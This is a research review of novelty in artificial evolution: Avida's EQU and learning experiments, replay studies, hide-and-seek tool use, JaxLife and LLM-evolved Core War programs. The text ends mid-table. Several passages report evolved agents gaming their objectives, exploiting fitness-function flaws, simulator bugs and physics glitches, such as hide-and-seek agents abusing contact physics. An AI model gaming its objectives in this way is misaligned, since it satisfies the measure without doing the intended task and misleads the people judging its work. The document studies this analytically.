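This scheme's terms can mislead. An innovation need not be useful, and even an extinction can count as one. "Emergence" is unrelated to Bedau's question of whether we can predict a result without simulation. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) keeps the three-way division but renames the categories, partly to avoid such confusion, and illustrates them with virtual creatures, which are simulated animals whose bodies can evolve.

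| What has to change | Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | Taylor's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Variation | Exploratory novelty | Limbs of a new length |
| The model | Innovation | Expansive novelty | Walking on legs, where creatures had only moved like snakes |
| The meta-model | Emergence | Transformational novelty | Flight, where creatures had only moved on land |

Tierra's first parasite can fit any of the three rows. If the model covers every possible sequence of Tierra's 32 instructions, the parasite is another such sequence, so it is variation in Banzhaf's terms and exploratory in Taylor's. If the model covers only programs that copy themselves and compete for memory, we have to add a type of program that reproduces using a neighbour's code, which makes the parasite an innovation, or expansive. If our concepts also did not allow one program to run another's code, the parasite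 would be emergence, or transformational.

The middle classification is the most reasonable. A model that lists only instruction sequences leaves out what makes the parasite interesting, and the third option does not account for Ray's design, which let programs execute each other's code. Because the classification depends heavily on the model, researchers should state the model before the run. Otherwise they can make a result look more or less important by changing the model afterwards.

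The two schemes differ when the same kind of novelty appears again. Banzhaf and colleagues compare it with the current model, which they update as the system changes. If parasites died out and later evolved again from a different host, the model would already include parasites, and the new ones could count as variation. Taylor compares every novelty with the initial model, so the new parasites would be expansive too. He does this because such changes open up further possibilities each time they happen. Banzhaf's rule is better for identifying when a kind of novelty first appears, while Taylor's is better for counting how often a system goes beyond its original description.

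*Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* (2021) proposes that expansive and transformational novelties arise when evolution uses a physical phenomenon for the first time or builds larger systems from existing ones. In a simulation, such novelties depend on how much the designers put into the world for agents to discover.

### Reports of surprise as evidence

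The Lehman collection, published as a preprint in 2018 and in *Artificial Life* in 2020, is the largest body of evidence in this report on novelty to designers. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, chose what they call a "greatest hits" selection, and made the contributors of those stories co-authors. The stories represent the work of more than 50 researchers.

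Surprising results from artificial evolution fall into four categories. In the first, evolution satisfied a badly chosen fitness function, and in the second, it took advantage of a bug. The third contains legitimate solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and the fourth contains results that resemble something in biology. The third category matters most for novelty, because results in the first two may show only that the experimenters made a mistake.

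The best-known case involves a six-legged robot. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a repertoire of gaits the robot could use if it was damaged. They used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time, which the team assumed was impossible. Evolution found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, so the robot's starting position did not count against it. This allowed the gait to meet the requirement, but the walking itself obeyed the simulation's physics.

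Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved programs in Avida to follow a trail of nutrients. The programs could sense whether they were on the trail and which way it turned, but not where it ended. They lost points for leaving the trail, and the researchers expected even the best program to take one step past the end. But in one run, a program got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. A fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different length.

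Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots with two light sensors. They wanted to see whether evolution would find a textbook design that connects each sensor to the opposite wheel and steers the robot towards a light. Some robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops that drifted towards it. Spinning worked at higher motor speeds than the textbook design, was less affected by differences between individual robots and left robots stuck in corners less often.

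First-hand accounts like these are good evidence that evolution can produce valid solutions its designers did not expect. In the strongest cases, the researchers also found out why the solution worked. Babak Hodjat's team suspected a bug when their system solved a signal-routing problem with apparently too few rules, so they tested the solution on every possible input and found it correct every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

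The collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Its 90 submissions could come from 9,000 runs if one run in 100 surprised its author, or from 9 million if one in 100,000 did. Nobody submitted the runs in which everything went as expected, and both the contributors and the editors had reasons to prefer striking stories. But many surprises probably never reached the editors, because researchers tend to fix the bug and leave the episode out of their papers. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common, which may well be true, but their sample cannot establish it. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, though that would also rely on self-reports.

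### Did the researchers just overlook something?

A sceptic might say that these researchers simply overlooked part of the search space. The elbow-walking robot seems to support this, because Cully's team had included the combination with no foot contact in their grid. The gait gave them what Boden describes as the surprise of an apparently impossible idea, but their setup already allowed it. Boden compares such discoveries to turning off a motorway onto a small road that was already on the map.

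Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes other people's surprises look more predictable than they were. This is a fair reason to believe researchers who say they were surprised, but it does not show that the solution was hard to find.

Watson and Ficici found that a very large part of the genetic search space produced spinning robots, while the textbook design needed a delicate balance and occupied only a tiny part. The sceptic is largely right in this case, since evolution found something common that people had not thought to look for. The self-copiers in BFF are a better case for evolution as a search, because they are so rare among random programs that nobody could have expected to find one by looking through a few examples.

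Rarity can also be misleading, because a population does not search the whole space evenly. Tierra's language allows 32⁴⁵, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, programs of 45 instructions, and the parasite 0045aaa is one of them. Yet evolution could reach it easily, because one bit flip in the ancestor was enough to produce it. Ray could not have recognised its importance from a list of possible programs, since its ability appears only beside a host.

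## How a new function arises from older ones

Tierra's first parasite was one bit flip away from a working program, but many useful abilities need dozens of instructions to work together, and no single mutation can supply them all. If half of such an ability gives a program no advantage, selection will not preserve that half until the rest evolves. Darwin faced the same problem with the eye, and answered that complex organs evolve through many intermediate stages and sometimes change function along the way.

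An innovation is a novelty that performs a function and persists because of that function. (Banzhaf and colleagues use the word more broadly.) A mutant program is an innovation only if its changed instructions do something that helps it leave descendants. Exaptation is the reuse of a part for a function that selection did not favour it for. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept animals warm before any feathered animal flew.

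Lenski and colleagues designed their 2003 Avida experiment to record every ancestor, so they could trace a complex function from its earliest parts to its first appearance.

### Building EQU from NAND

The programs in this experiment could read 32-bit strings, modify them and output the result. A program received extra processor time for performing any of the nine logic functions, but only if all 32 bits of its answer were correct, and only once per function in its lifetime. The hardest function, EQU ("equals"), compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ.

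Avida's language has only one logic instruction, nand ("not and"), which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Programs have to build every other function from it. If A is 0011 and B is 0101, the four positions cover every possible pair of bits, and five nand operations produce EQU:

| Step | Operation | Result | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 1110 | NAND |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N (B or not A) |
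| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N (A or not B) |
| 4 | Step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR (1 where A and B differ) |
| 5 | Step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU |

The last step works because combining a string with itself under nand flips every bit. An exhaustive search showed that EQU needs at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. A program also needs instructions to fetch the inputs, move strings between registers and output the answer. The shortest EQU program the researchers managed to write had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

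Performing a function multiplied a program's running speed by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nand operations that can produce that function. Because these rewards multiply together, a program that performed all nine functions ran 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. The ancestor performed none, and no single mutation could enable it to perform even the easiest one.

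### The fifty populations

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues measured the path to it in steps, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. The first EQU program in each population appeared after 51 to 721 steps, although 16 mutations could in principle have been enough. This program differed from its parent by one mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and by two in the other four. These final mutations included substitutions, insertions, deletions and a small duplication, so EQU did not depend on one particular mutation.

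In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it, even though they produced more distinct programs, averaging 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the first set, because their genomes tended to be smaller and quicker to copy. With no successes in 50 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference from the first set's 46%.

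### One lineage, step by step

In one of the successful populations, the researchers traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end of the run. The line had 344 steps, and EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the beneficial steps gave the program a logic function that its parent lacked, and six of those thirteen replaced simpler functions with more complex ones.

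Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%. Mutations like these can spread by hitchhiking, in which a beneficial mutation soon arises in the same genome and carries them along. Two others cut fitness by more than half. One of these damaged the copying routine, and the next mutation in the lineage repaired it.

The other came at step 110 and destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two individuals had this genotype. One of them produced an offspring with a further mutation, which created EQU but also destroyed AND. Losing NAND divided the lineage's speed by 2, losing AND divided it by 4, and gaining EQU multiplied it by 32. Counting only these three functions, the new program ran four times as fast as its grandparent.

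When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation from step 110 in the first EQU program, the program lost EQU. The mutation was therefore necessary for EQU in this program, not a hitchhiker that happened to precede a very beneficial mutation. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and in three of those five, reversing it destroyed EQU.

The genotype that produced the right mutation had only two members, and any particular substitution is rare. This may seem an unlikely stroke of luck because a line of descent traced back from the winner contains only the few harmful mutants that led to it. Populations produce such mutants all the time, and nearly all of their lines die out.

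### Knocking out one instruction at a time

The first program in this lineage to perform EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each one in turn with an instruction that does nothing, and checked which functions the altered program could still perform. Thirty-five of the 60 replacements destroyed EQU. A single mutation had produced EQU, but the function depended on dozens of instructions that were already in the program.

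The same test showed that, of the 35 instructions EQU needed, 22 were also necessary for simpler logic functions and three for copying. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor and 27 had arisen by mutation, and all but one of those 27 were in place before any program in the line had performed EQU. This is very direct evidence of exaptation, because the record shows both the parts and the order in which they arrived. More than 22 instructions may have been reused, because the program had lost NAND and AND by then and the test could not detect instructions that had once served only those two functions.

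Single knock-outs can miss instructions that have a backup. If two instructions can do the same job, removing either one leaves the function intact, so both look unnecessary. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the researchers' own program, but closer inspection showed that it had this kind of redundancy. The counts for the 23 first EQU programs, which ranged from 17 to 43 with a median of 28, are therefore minimums.

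### The staircase objection

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. The complaint has some force, because they chose to reward EQU, wrote the checks for all nine functions, and set rewards that doubled with each extra nand operation. Even the shortest route to EQU passes through NAND, OR_N and XOR, all of which earned rewards. On this view, the populations only followed steps that the designers had laid out.

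They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that the failure of the EQU-only populations confirms this. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's idea. It does less to answer how much of the result came from the designers, since nobody in nature draws up a list of useful intermediates.

A further experiment provides better evidence on that question. The researchers set up 36 reward schemes, each of which left out one or two of the eight simpler functions, and evolved ten populations under each. EQU appeared at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). When every function earned a reward, the figure was 46%, and a difference this small could be due to chance (p = 0.076). So none of the rewards for simpler functions, alone or in pairs, was essential for EQU to evolve. The researchers tested removing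 one, two or all eight of these rewards, but not three to seven, so the results don't show how many can be removed before populations stop evolving EQU.

Lenski and colleagues also point out that each simpler function was absent from the parent of at least one of the first EQU programs. This is weaker evidence, because a parent can lack a function that its ancestors used. In the lineage above, the parent lacked NAND only because the previous mutation had destroyed it.

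The rewards depended only on a program's output, and a program that got 31 of the 32 bits right earned nothing, so the rewards gave no guidance on how to assemble any one function. The first EQU programs ranged from 49 to 356 instructions in length and reached the function by different routes. The designers had chosen EQU and written their own program for it, but the evolved programs were new to them because they combined the listed primitives in ways nobody had written.

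### Learning without a list of skills

A later Avida experiment rewarded progress on a task without rewarding any intermediate skills. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) placed each organism at the start of a winding trail of nutrients. Its score rose each time it reached a new nutrient location and fell each time it stepped onto empty ground. At each bend, a number indicated whether to turn left or right, but the simulator chose new numbers for each organism. A genome therefore could not encode their meaning, and each organism had to work it out during its life and remember it. The designers supplied instructions for sensing, turning and stepping, but did not directly reward memory or learning.

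In one experiment, 150 populations evolved on trails that began with a predictable pattern, and 11 of them evolved organisms that finished the trail by learning what a cue meant. In a second experiment, the cues swapped meanings about 85% of the way along the trail, and 10 of 900 populations evolved organisms that could relearn the cues as often as they changed. In all 21 lineages, organisms evolved to move, then to sense, then to navigate by reflex, and only then to learn.

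In one lineage, a single mutation turned a reflex into learning and raised the average score from 81% to 98% of the maximum. Before the mutation, an organism that took a wrong turn stepped back and tried the other direction, but it made the same mistake at the next bend. Its genome also contained code for storing a cue in memory, but this code gave it no benefit. The mutation made the organism store the current cue after recovering from a wrong turn. Error recovery, which had evolved because it returned organisms to the trail, now also determined which cue they remembered.

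Pontes and colleagues concluded that learning depends on reflexes that evolve first, and that a predictable start to the trail lets those reflexes evolve. They based the second conclusion on a control with random starts, in which none of 50 populations evolved learning. In a doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, Ferguson (2024) later found learning in 50 of 4,000 populations (1.25%) on completely random paths. At that rate, more than half of all sets of 50 populations would contain no successes. But the set-ups differed. Ferguson's organisms could return to the path with a single instruction, whereas none of the random-start organisms in the earlier control got past the first turn. A predictable start evidently helps, but learning can evolve without one if mistakes are easier to correct.

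### Restarting evolution from stored ancestors

Replay experiments can show when a function became likely to evolve, whereas knock-outs show only which parts the finished function needs. Researchers restart evolution many times from a stored ancestor, with different random numbers each time, and measure the share of restarts that produce the function, which they call the ancestor's potentiation. If potentiation rises sharply from one ancestor to the next, something that changed between them made the function more likely to evolve.

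The method comes from work on bacteria. In 2008, Blount and colleagues used it on frozen samples of an *E. coli* population that had unexpectedly evolved the ability to live on citrate. They found that later samples were more likely to evolve this ability again.

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, applied the method to a simplified version of the trail task, in which 16 of 200 populations had evolved learning. They chose four lineages and restarted evolution 50 times from every 50th step, then from every step in the stretch where the chance of evolving learning rose most. In each lineage, one step raised that chance by 36 to 64 percentage points.

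| Lineage | Step with the largest rise | What changed | Effect on fitness at the time | Step at which learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | An instruction in the main loop became redundant, so a later mutation could replace it | None | 537 |
| B | 104 | A left turn came earlier and avoided an endless loop | Beneficial | 195 |
| C | 279 | A test for "equal" replaced a test for "less than" | Harmful | 305 |
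| D | 548 | The main loop gained a comparison that did nothing useful yet | None | 556 |

The largest rise, 64 points, came from the harmful mutation in lineage C. Organisms in that lineage could already learn, but only when the number for "left" was smaller than the number for "right". The mutation introduced a new test that eventually removed this limitation but at first destroyed the ability to learn. Six steps later, another mutation combined with the first to raise fitness well above its earlier level.

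Potentiation can also fall. In lineage A, the chance of learning passed 50% at step 432 but fell back to 20% by step 480. The genome had contained code that stored the cue for a left turn. Nothing used this code yet, so selection did not preserve it, and mutations broke it.

Three of the four lineages were the shortest that led to learning, which might have made sudden jumps look more typical than they are. Ferguson therefore replayed all 50 successful lineages from the later experiment. The largest single-step rise in each ranged from 20 to 88 points, with a mean of about 42, and he reports that all 50 were statistically significant. The smallest of these rises are doubtful, because with 50 restarts per ancestor, the difference between two neighbouring estimates can have a standard error of about 10 points. The largest of about 50 such differences could easily reach 20 points by chance.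 Rises of 40 points or more are much too large to explain this way, so sudden jumps seem to be common in this system.

Ferguson also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. One of them had at some point reached a 46% chance of evolving it, which a record of what evolved would not show.

In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) tried the method outside Avida. They evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs each to label whole numbers as small, large or neither. Only three populations found a perfect solution within 200 generations. They restarted each of these three 100 times from every generation up to the solution, for roughly 37,000 runs in all.

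In the first population, the best program's score rose from 48% to 75% of the training cases at generation 28, but this barely changed the chance that the population would eventually find a solution. That chance jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, while the best score stayed at 75%. Someone who followed only the scores would have picked generation 28 as the turning point instead of generation 39. In the second population, the chance jumped from 5% to 62% just as the best score rose from 75% to 76%.

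A replay shows when the odds changed, but finding out why takes further work. In the second population, two mutations occurred in the main line at the decisive generation. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest building versions with only one of the two and restarting evolution from each. The first population is harder to explain because its main line did not change at the decisive generation. Each restart began with a copy of the whole population, so the cause may lie in programs outside that line.

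## Tools and tactics that arise from competition

The tasks in the Avida experiments stayed the same throughout a run, and a program earned the same reward for performing EQU whatever its neighbours could do. When agents compete directly, the value of a behaviour depends on what their opponents do, which also changes. Researchers have reported that simulated agents learn to use tools under these conditions, so we first need to define a tool.

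### What counts as a tool

*Dog Stick Chewing* quotes the updated version of the most widely used definition of tool use, which comes from the book *Animal Tool Behavior*. An animal uses a tool when it employs an object outside its own body to change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself more efficiently. The object must be loose, or attached but manipulable. The animal must hold and manipulate it during or before use, and be responsible for orienting it properly.

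These conditions exclude many everyday uses of objects. *Robot tool use* points out that if any object used for a goal were a tool, a robot would be using one whenever it stood on the floor. According to the review, a chimpanzee that cracks a nut with a rock is using a tool, but researchers disagree about whether one that cracks a nut against a fixed anvil is too.

The definition does not require the animal to understand what it is doing. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* notes that the book deliberately left cognition aside. This makes the definition easy to apply to simulated agents, whose handling of objects we can observe directly. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* is stricter, reserving the term "flexible tool users" for species that can create or use an object to solve a problem.

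*Impacted Bones* reports that definitions also differ on whether the animal has to make the tool. An agent can use an object as it finds it, like the chimpanzee with the rock, or modify it first, for example by stripping the leaves off a twig. It can also make a tool by producing something that does a job its materials could not do before.

### How one side's success becomes the other side's problem

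In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues explain why competition might produce new behaviour. They imagine someone playing alone on a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to place stones along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones that get in the way, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia.

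An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that interacting agents create for one another. A challenge here is a change in how well one behaviour works compared with the alternatives. Suppose seekers learn to get over walls. Sheltering behind a wall now protects the hiders less, and blocking the seekers' route, which previously gained the hiders nothing, becomes useful. Ordinary learning or selection then moves the hiders towards blocking, which gives the seekers a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", because each side pursues only what works best at the time but has to try new things as that changes. They apply the idea to evolution as well as learning, and it also describes Tierra's parasites and the hosts that resisted them.

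The process can also cycle. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors each new champion only has to beat the previous one. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. The fourth champion is the same as the first, although the series of wins over predecessors looks like steady improvement. Against a fixed panel of one rock, one paper and one scissors, every champion gets one win, one draw and one loss.

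Agents can also cycle through strategies in more complex games. If they forget how to beat an old strategy, it can return and succeed again. Designers of self-play systems therefore usually make agents play against a large and varied set of earlier opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has to face all three moves gains nothing by switching between them, so it has no reason to keep cycling. It could only do better with a strategy outside the cycle, which rock-paper-scissors lacks but a more complex game might have.

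Some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several standard human sequences and later dropped some of them in favor of new variations.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) set up this kind of contest as a game of hide-and-seek between two teams. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated physical world with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly placed walls. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96. After that, hiders receive a reward of 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but no reward depends on touching a box or a ramp.

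The agents can move, turn, grab an object in front of them, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Grabbing and locking are therefore built-in actions, and the ramps are already in the environment.

These agents learned by self-play and did not reproduce or inherit anything from a parent. All of them ran copies of the same neural network, which a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted. As training went on, the two sides developed six phases of strategy:

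| Phase | What changes | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and shelter inside | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers bring a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building | About 110 million |
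| Box surfing | Seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues report that reaching ramp defence with their default settings took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of large-scale training. The hiders did not regain their advantage in the last phase, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

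Three of the six phases involve tool use by the definition from animal research. A seeker that carries a ramp to a wall and climbs it is clearly using a tool, because it positions the ramp and uses it to change its own location. Fort building also qualifies if being hidden counts as a change in the hider's condition. *Tool manipulation by rats (Rattus norvegicus) according to the position of food* cites an alternative definition by St Amant and Horton that fits fort building more easily, because it includes using objects to affect the flow of information between the user and its surroundings. Box surfing qualifies because the seeker holds and steers the box, although the ramp it climbs is more like the chimpanzee's anvil, since the hiders put it there. Ramp defence and surf defence only deprive the other side of its tools.

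The agents could not reshape boxes. The forts come closest to tool making, because several boxes and a wall can enclose a space that no single box could.

### What the researchers did not expect

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. Box surfing was possible because the simulator lets an agent propel itself even when it is off the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it moves the box too. Quanta Magazine reported that the team had predicted chasing, hiding and forts but not surfing, and Inverse quoted Baker as saying that surfing probably surprised them most. Both reports rely on recollections, but the paper gives the same account.

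Fort building recombines actions that the designers listed, whereas box surfing depends on a feature of the world that nobody had listed as a way to travel. The direct test would be to make the pushing force work only on the ground and see whether seekers still surf. (Surfing does help seekers find hiders, so whether it counts as gaming the objective is debatable.)

The agents also found exploits outside the six phases. According to Packt Hub, hiders abused the simulator's contact physics to remove ramps from the play area instead of just locking them at its edge. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, acknowledged that it had not known its environment allowed some of the six main strategies.

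In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This strategy didn't depend on a quirk of the game's physics.

### What competition needed

Competition did not produce these strategies in every version of the game. In one-on-one games without walls, agents got through only two phases, and hiders used boxes as moving shields instead of building forts. Agents trained with small batches of data never learned ramp defence. The actions available to agents also affected their tactics. In a simpler arena where agents could not lock ramps, hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

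For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. These agents moved boxes with no apparent purpose, and moved them much less when the reward depended on the whole scene rather than only the boxes' positions. This supports the claim that competition led agents to move boxes purposefully, which curiosity alone did not.

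The effects of competition also depend on what the world contains. Neural MMO has no loose objects for agents to turn into tools. Its agents compete for food and water on a map of tiles. OpenAI found that agents explored more widely when there were more competitors, and that separate populations spread out to different areas.

### Did the skills transfer?

Hide-and-seek agents' scores depend on their opponents, so a rising score is not enough to tell whether the agents have gained a general ability. Baker and colleagues therefore trained the agents further on five new tasks and compared them with networks that started from random weights and with agents that had trained on an exploration reward.

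| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
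| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most striking because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Agents from the first phase, which had not yet used tools, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later phases. Memory seems to have improved more, since agents from the sixth phase scored 20% higher than those from the first on the lock-and-return task.

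Baker and colleagues suspect that the network learned its skills in an entangled form that is hard to reuse. The tests may also understate what the agents could do, because the researchers reset the network's final layer before each new task, which could disrupt an existing skill. Even so, the results give little support for a claim of flexible tool use. The agents could use boxes expertly in one game, but there is no good evidence that they had learned what boxes are useful for.

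### Programmable robots in JaxLife

*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gave evolving agents a much more powerful kind of tool, robots that do not reproduce or use energy and that act several times for every step an agent takes. Each agent has a neural network with a short-term memory, needs energy to survive, and can reproduce once it has enough. Its offspring inherits the network's weights with random changes.

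An agent programs a robot by sending it a message. The robot combines its own memory with messages from its two nearest neighbours, using operations such as copying, multiplying or looking up a value in a table. The result determines what the robot does. It can move, push agents or make the ground more fertile.

Lu and colleagues first programmed some robots by hand to show what was possible. One design moved across the map improving the soil, another patrolled back and forth, and a third carried agents around. They also arranged a row of robots to compute Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a line of cells that can in principle carry out any computation. An unlimited JaxLife world could therefore run any program, but the demonstration doesn't show whether evolution would find a useful one.

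The evolved behaviour was far simpler. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began travelling along diagonal stripes of fertile ground. Robots moved along the same stripes and helped raise food production. Energy use rose sharply while this lasted, then fell when the pattern collapsed.

Lu and colleagues' evidence that this is tool use is mostly that the robots' soil-improving activity peaked at the same time as the stripes. Robots respond to nearby agents' messages, so they might have followed the stripes even if the agents had not evolved to direct them. Removing the robots, or scrambling the messages they receive, would show whether the agents depended on programming them. For future work, Lu and colleagues suggest disabling parts of the simulation and looking for conditions that would encourage agents to interact with the robots more. They also warn that results vary wildly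 with the starting conditions.

The designers supplied the robots' bodies, their free energy, their ability to improve soil and the means of programming them. What could evolve was the content of the messages and when agents sent them. At best, this is modification of a ready-made tool. It is still closer to the question of evolved tools than hide-and-seek is, because the agents' behaviour changed through inheritance and selection. (The much larger grid world of Bejjani and colleagues had no objects for agents to pick up or program.)

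### Core War with a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (2026) studies competition between programs instead of bodies. In the game Core War, a program wins by making its opponents crash, for example by writing a halting instruction into their path. Each run begins with one human-written program. In the first round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025) evolves a program to defeat it. In each later round, the model evolves another program to defeat the earlier winners, which no longer change.

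Within a round, the language model takes the place of random mutation. It receives a program and a short manual for the programming language, and tries to write a better version. The search uses MAP-Elites to keep the best program for each combination of memory use and number of parallel threads started. The search did worse when the researchers kept only the single best program.

The score rewards programs for surviving and for outlasting others. In a battle of N programs over T steps, the programs still running at each step share N/T points equally. If two programs fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

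A preliminary experiment measured how much the search adds to what the model can already write. A program that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of 294 human-written programs on average. The researchers then ran a separate search against each human program. At least one of the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, counting those evolved against that same opponent. A single evolved program beat or tied with 27.9% on average.

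The main experiment ran for many rounds from each of 96 human-written programs and tested the winners against 317 human-written programs that the study treats as unseen. On average, later winners beat or tied with more of these programs. This is much better evidence of progress than victories over earlier winners, because the test panel stayed the same. One program that the researchers chose as an example beat 80% of the panel. However, human code may have contributed to these gains, because each round's search starts from previous winners, which include the original human-written program according to the method description.

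Cycles in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77% less common when programs had to face up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one. Performance against the human-written programs improved in both cases, so a population can make progress despite some cycling.

The 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which the study compares to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The study describes each program's behaviour by its scores against all 317 human opponents, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The programs' code did not converge in the same way. The study measured code by converting it into a list of numbers with a text-analysis model. This method is crude, but the numbers predicted moderately well how a program would do against the human opponents.

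The convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. Some of it may reflect better play, because two programs that each beat 80% of a panel must have at least 60% of the panel in common among their victories, whereas two that each beat half may have none. All 96 runs also used the same language model, instructions and scoring rule, any of which could have made the programs behave similarly. Repeating the experiment with different language models would help to separate the effects of competition from those of the model.

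## Capability gain and the tests that show it

A capability gain is a measured improvement in agents' performance on a stated test, compared with that of their ancestors or a control group. Agents can behave in a new way without gaining a new ability. For example, the hide-and-seek agents practiced building forts, but this gave them no advantage on a separate shelter-building task.

Correcting a known failure doesn't establish a capability gain. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) had a small language model rewrite its own instructions for answering 180 reasoning questions. Before each rewrite, the model saw one question it had answered wrong, along with the correct answer. Of 27 usable rewrites, 14 corrected that question, about twice the rate for the model's other errors. But the average rewrite corrected about 10 of the 37 wrong answers and made about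 44 of the 143 right answers wrong, so the overall score fell by 19 percentage points.

### The tests

| Test | What researchers do | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors | Give early and late agents the same test | A higher score that comes from weaker opponents or easier conditions |
| Held-out tasks | Use tasks that played no part in selection | Agents that have only adapted to the tasks that selected them |
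| Knock-out | Remove one part of a finished agent | A part that is present but does nothing |
| Repeated runs | Start again with different random numbers | A lucky run |
| Missing cause | Evolve another population without the suspected cause | An ability that would have evolved anyway |
| Neutral shadow | Keep the same births and deaths but choose at random who reproduces | Changes that persist by chance |

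A knock-out and a missing-cause control can lead to different conclusions about the same part. Blinding an evolved agent shows whether it uses its eyes, much as Lenski and colleagues tested single instructions in Avida by disabling them. Evolving a population that never had eyes shows whether it can find another way to do the same job.

Selection makes held-out tasks especially important, because the agent with the best score usually had some luck. Suppose 40 agents are equally good, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be about 6.5 points above the agents' true ability. Retesting the top scorer on held-out tasks removes this bias.

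### An ecology without a goal

Bejjani and colleagues gave their agents no reward or task, so the researchers had to infer the agents' abilities from what happened to the population and its food. They used square grids from 64 to 1,024 cells a side and scaled the starting population from 128 to 32,768. All agents could sense their own bodies and the resources in their own cell. Some also had a compass, and others had a compass and a view of the surrounding 7 × 7 cells. The researchers enabled attacking in the vision experiments.

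The compass experiments mostly took place on a beach beside an ocean. Early agents sometimes wandered onto land, failed to find the water again and died, leaving their biomass behind. Agents need biomass to reproduce and the total never changes, so the population in the water shrank as biomass piled up on land. In some runs, agents then evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and they recorded a mining event when the loose biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

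| Cells per side | With compass: runs that mined | With compass: runs that died out | Without compass: runs that mined | Without compass: runs that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
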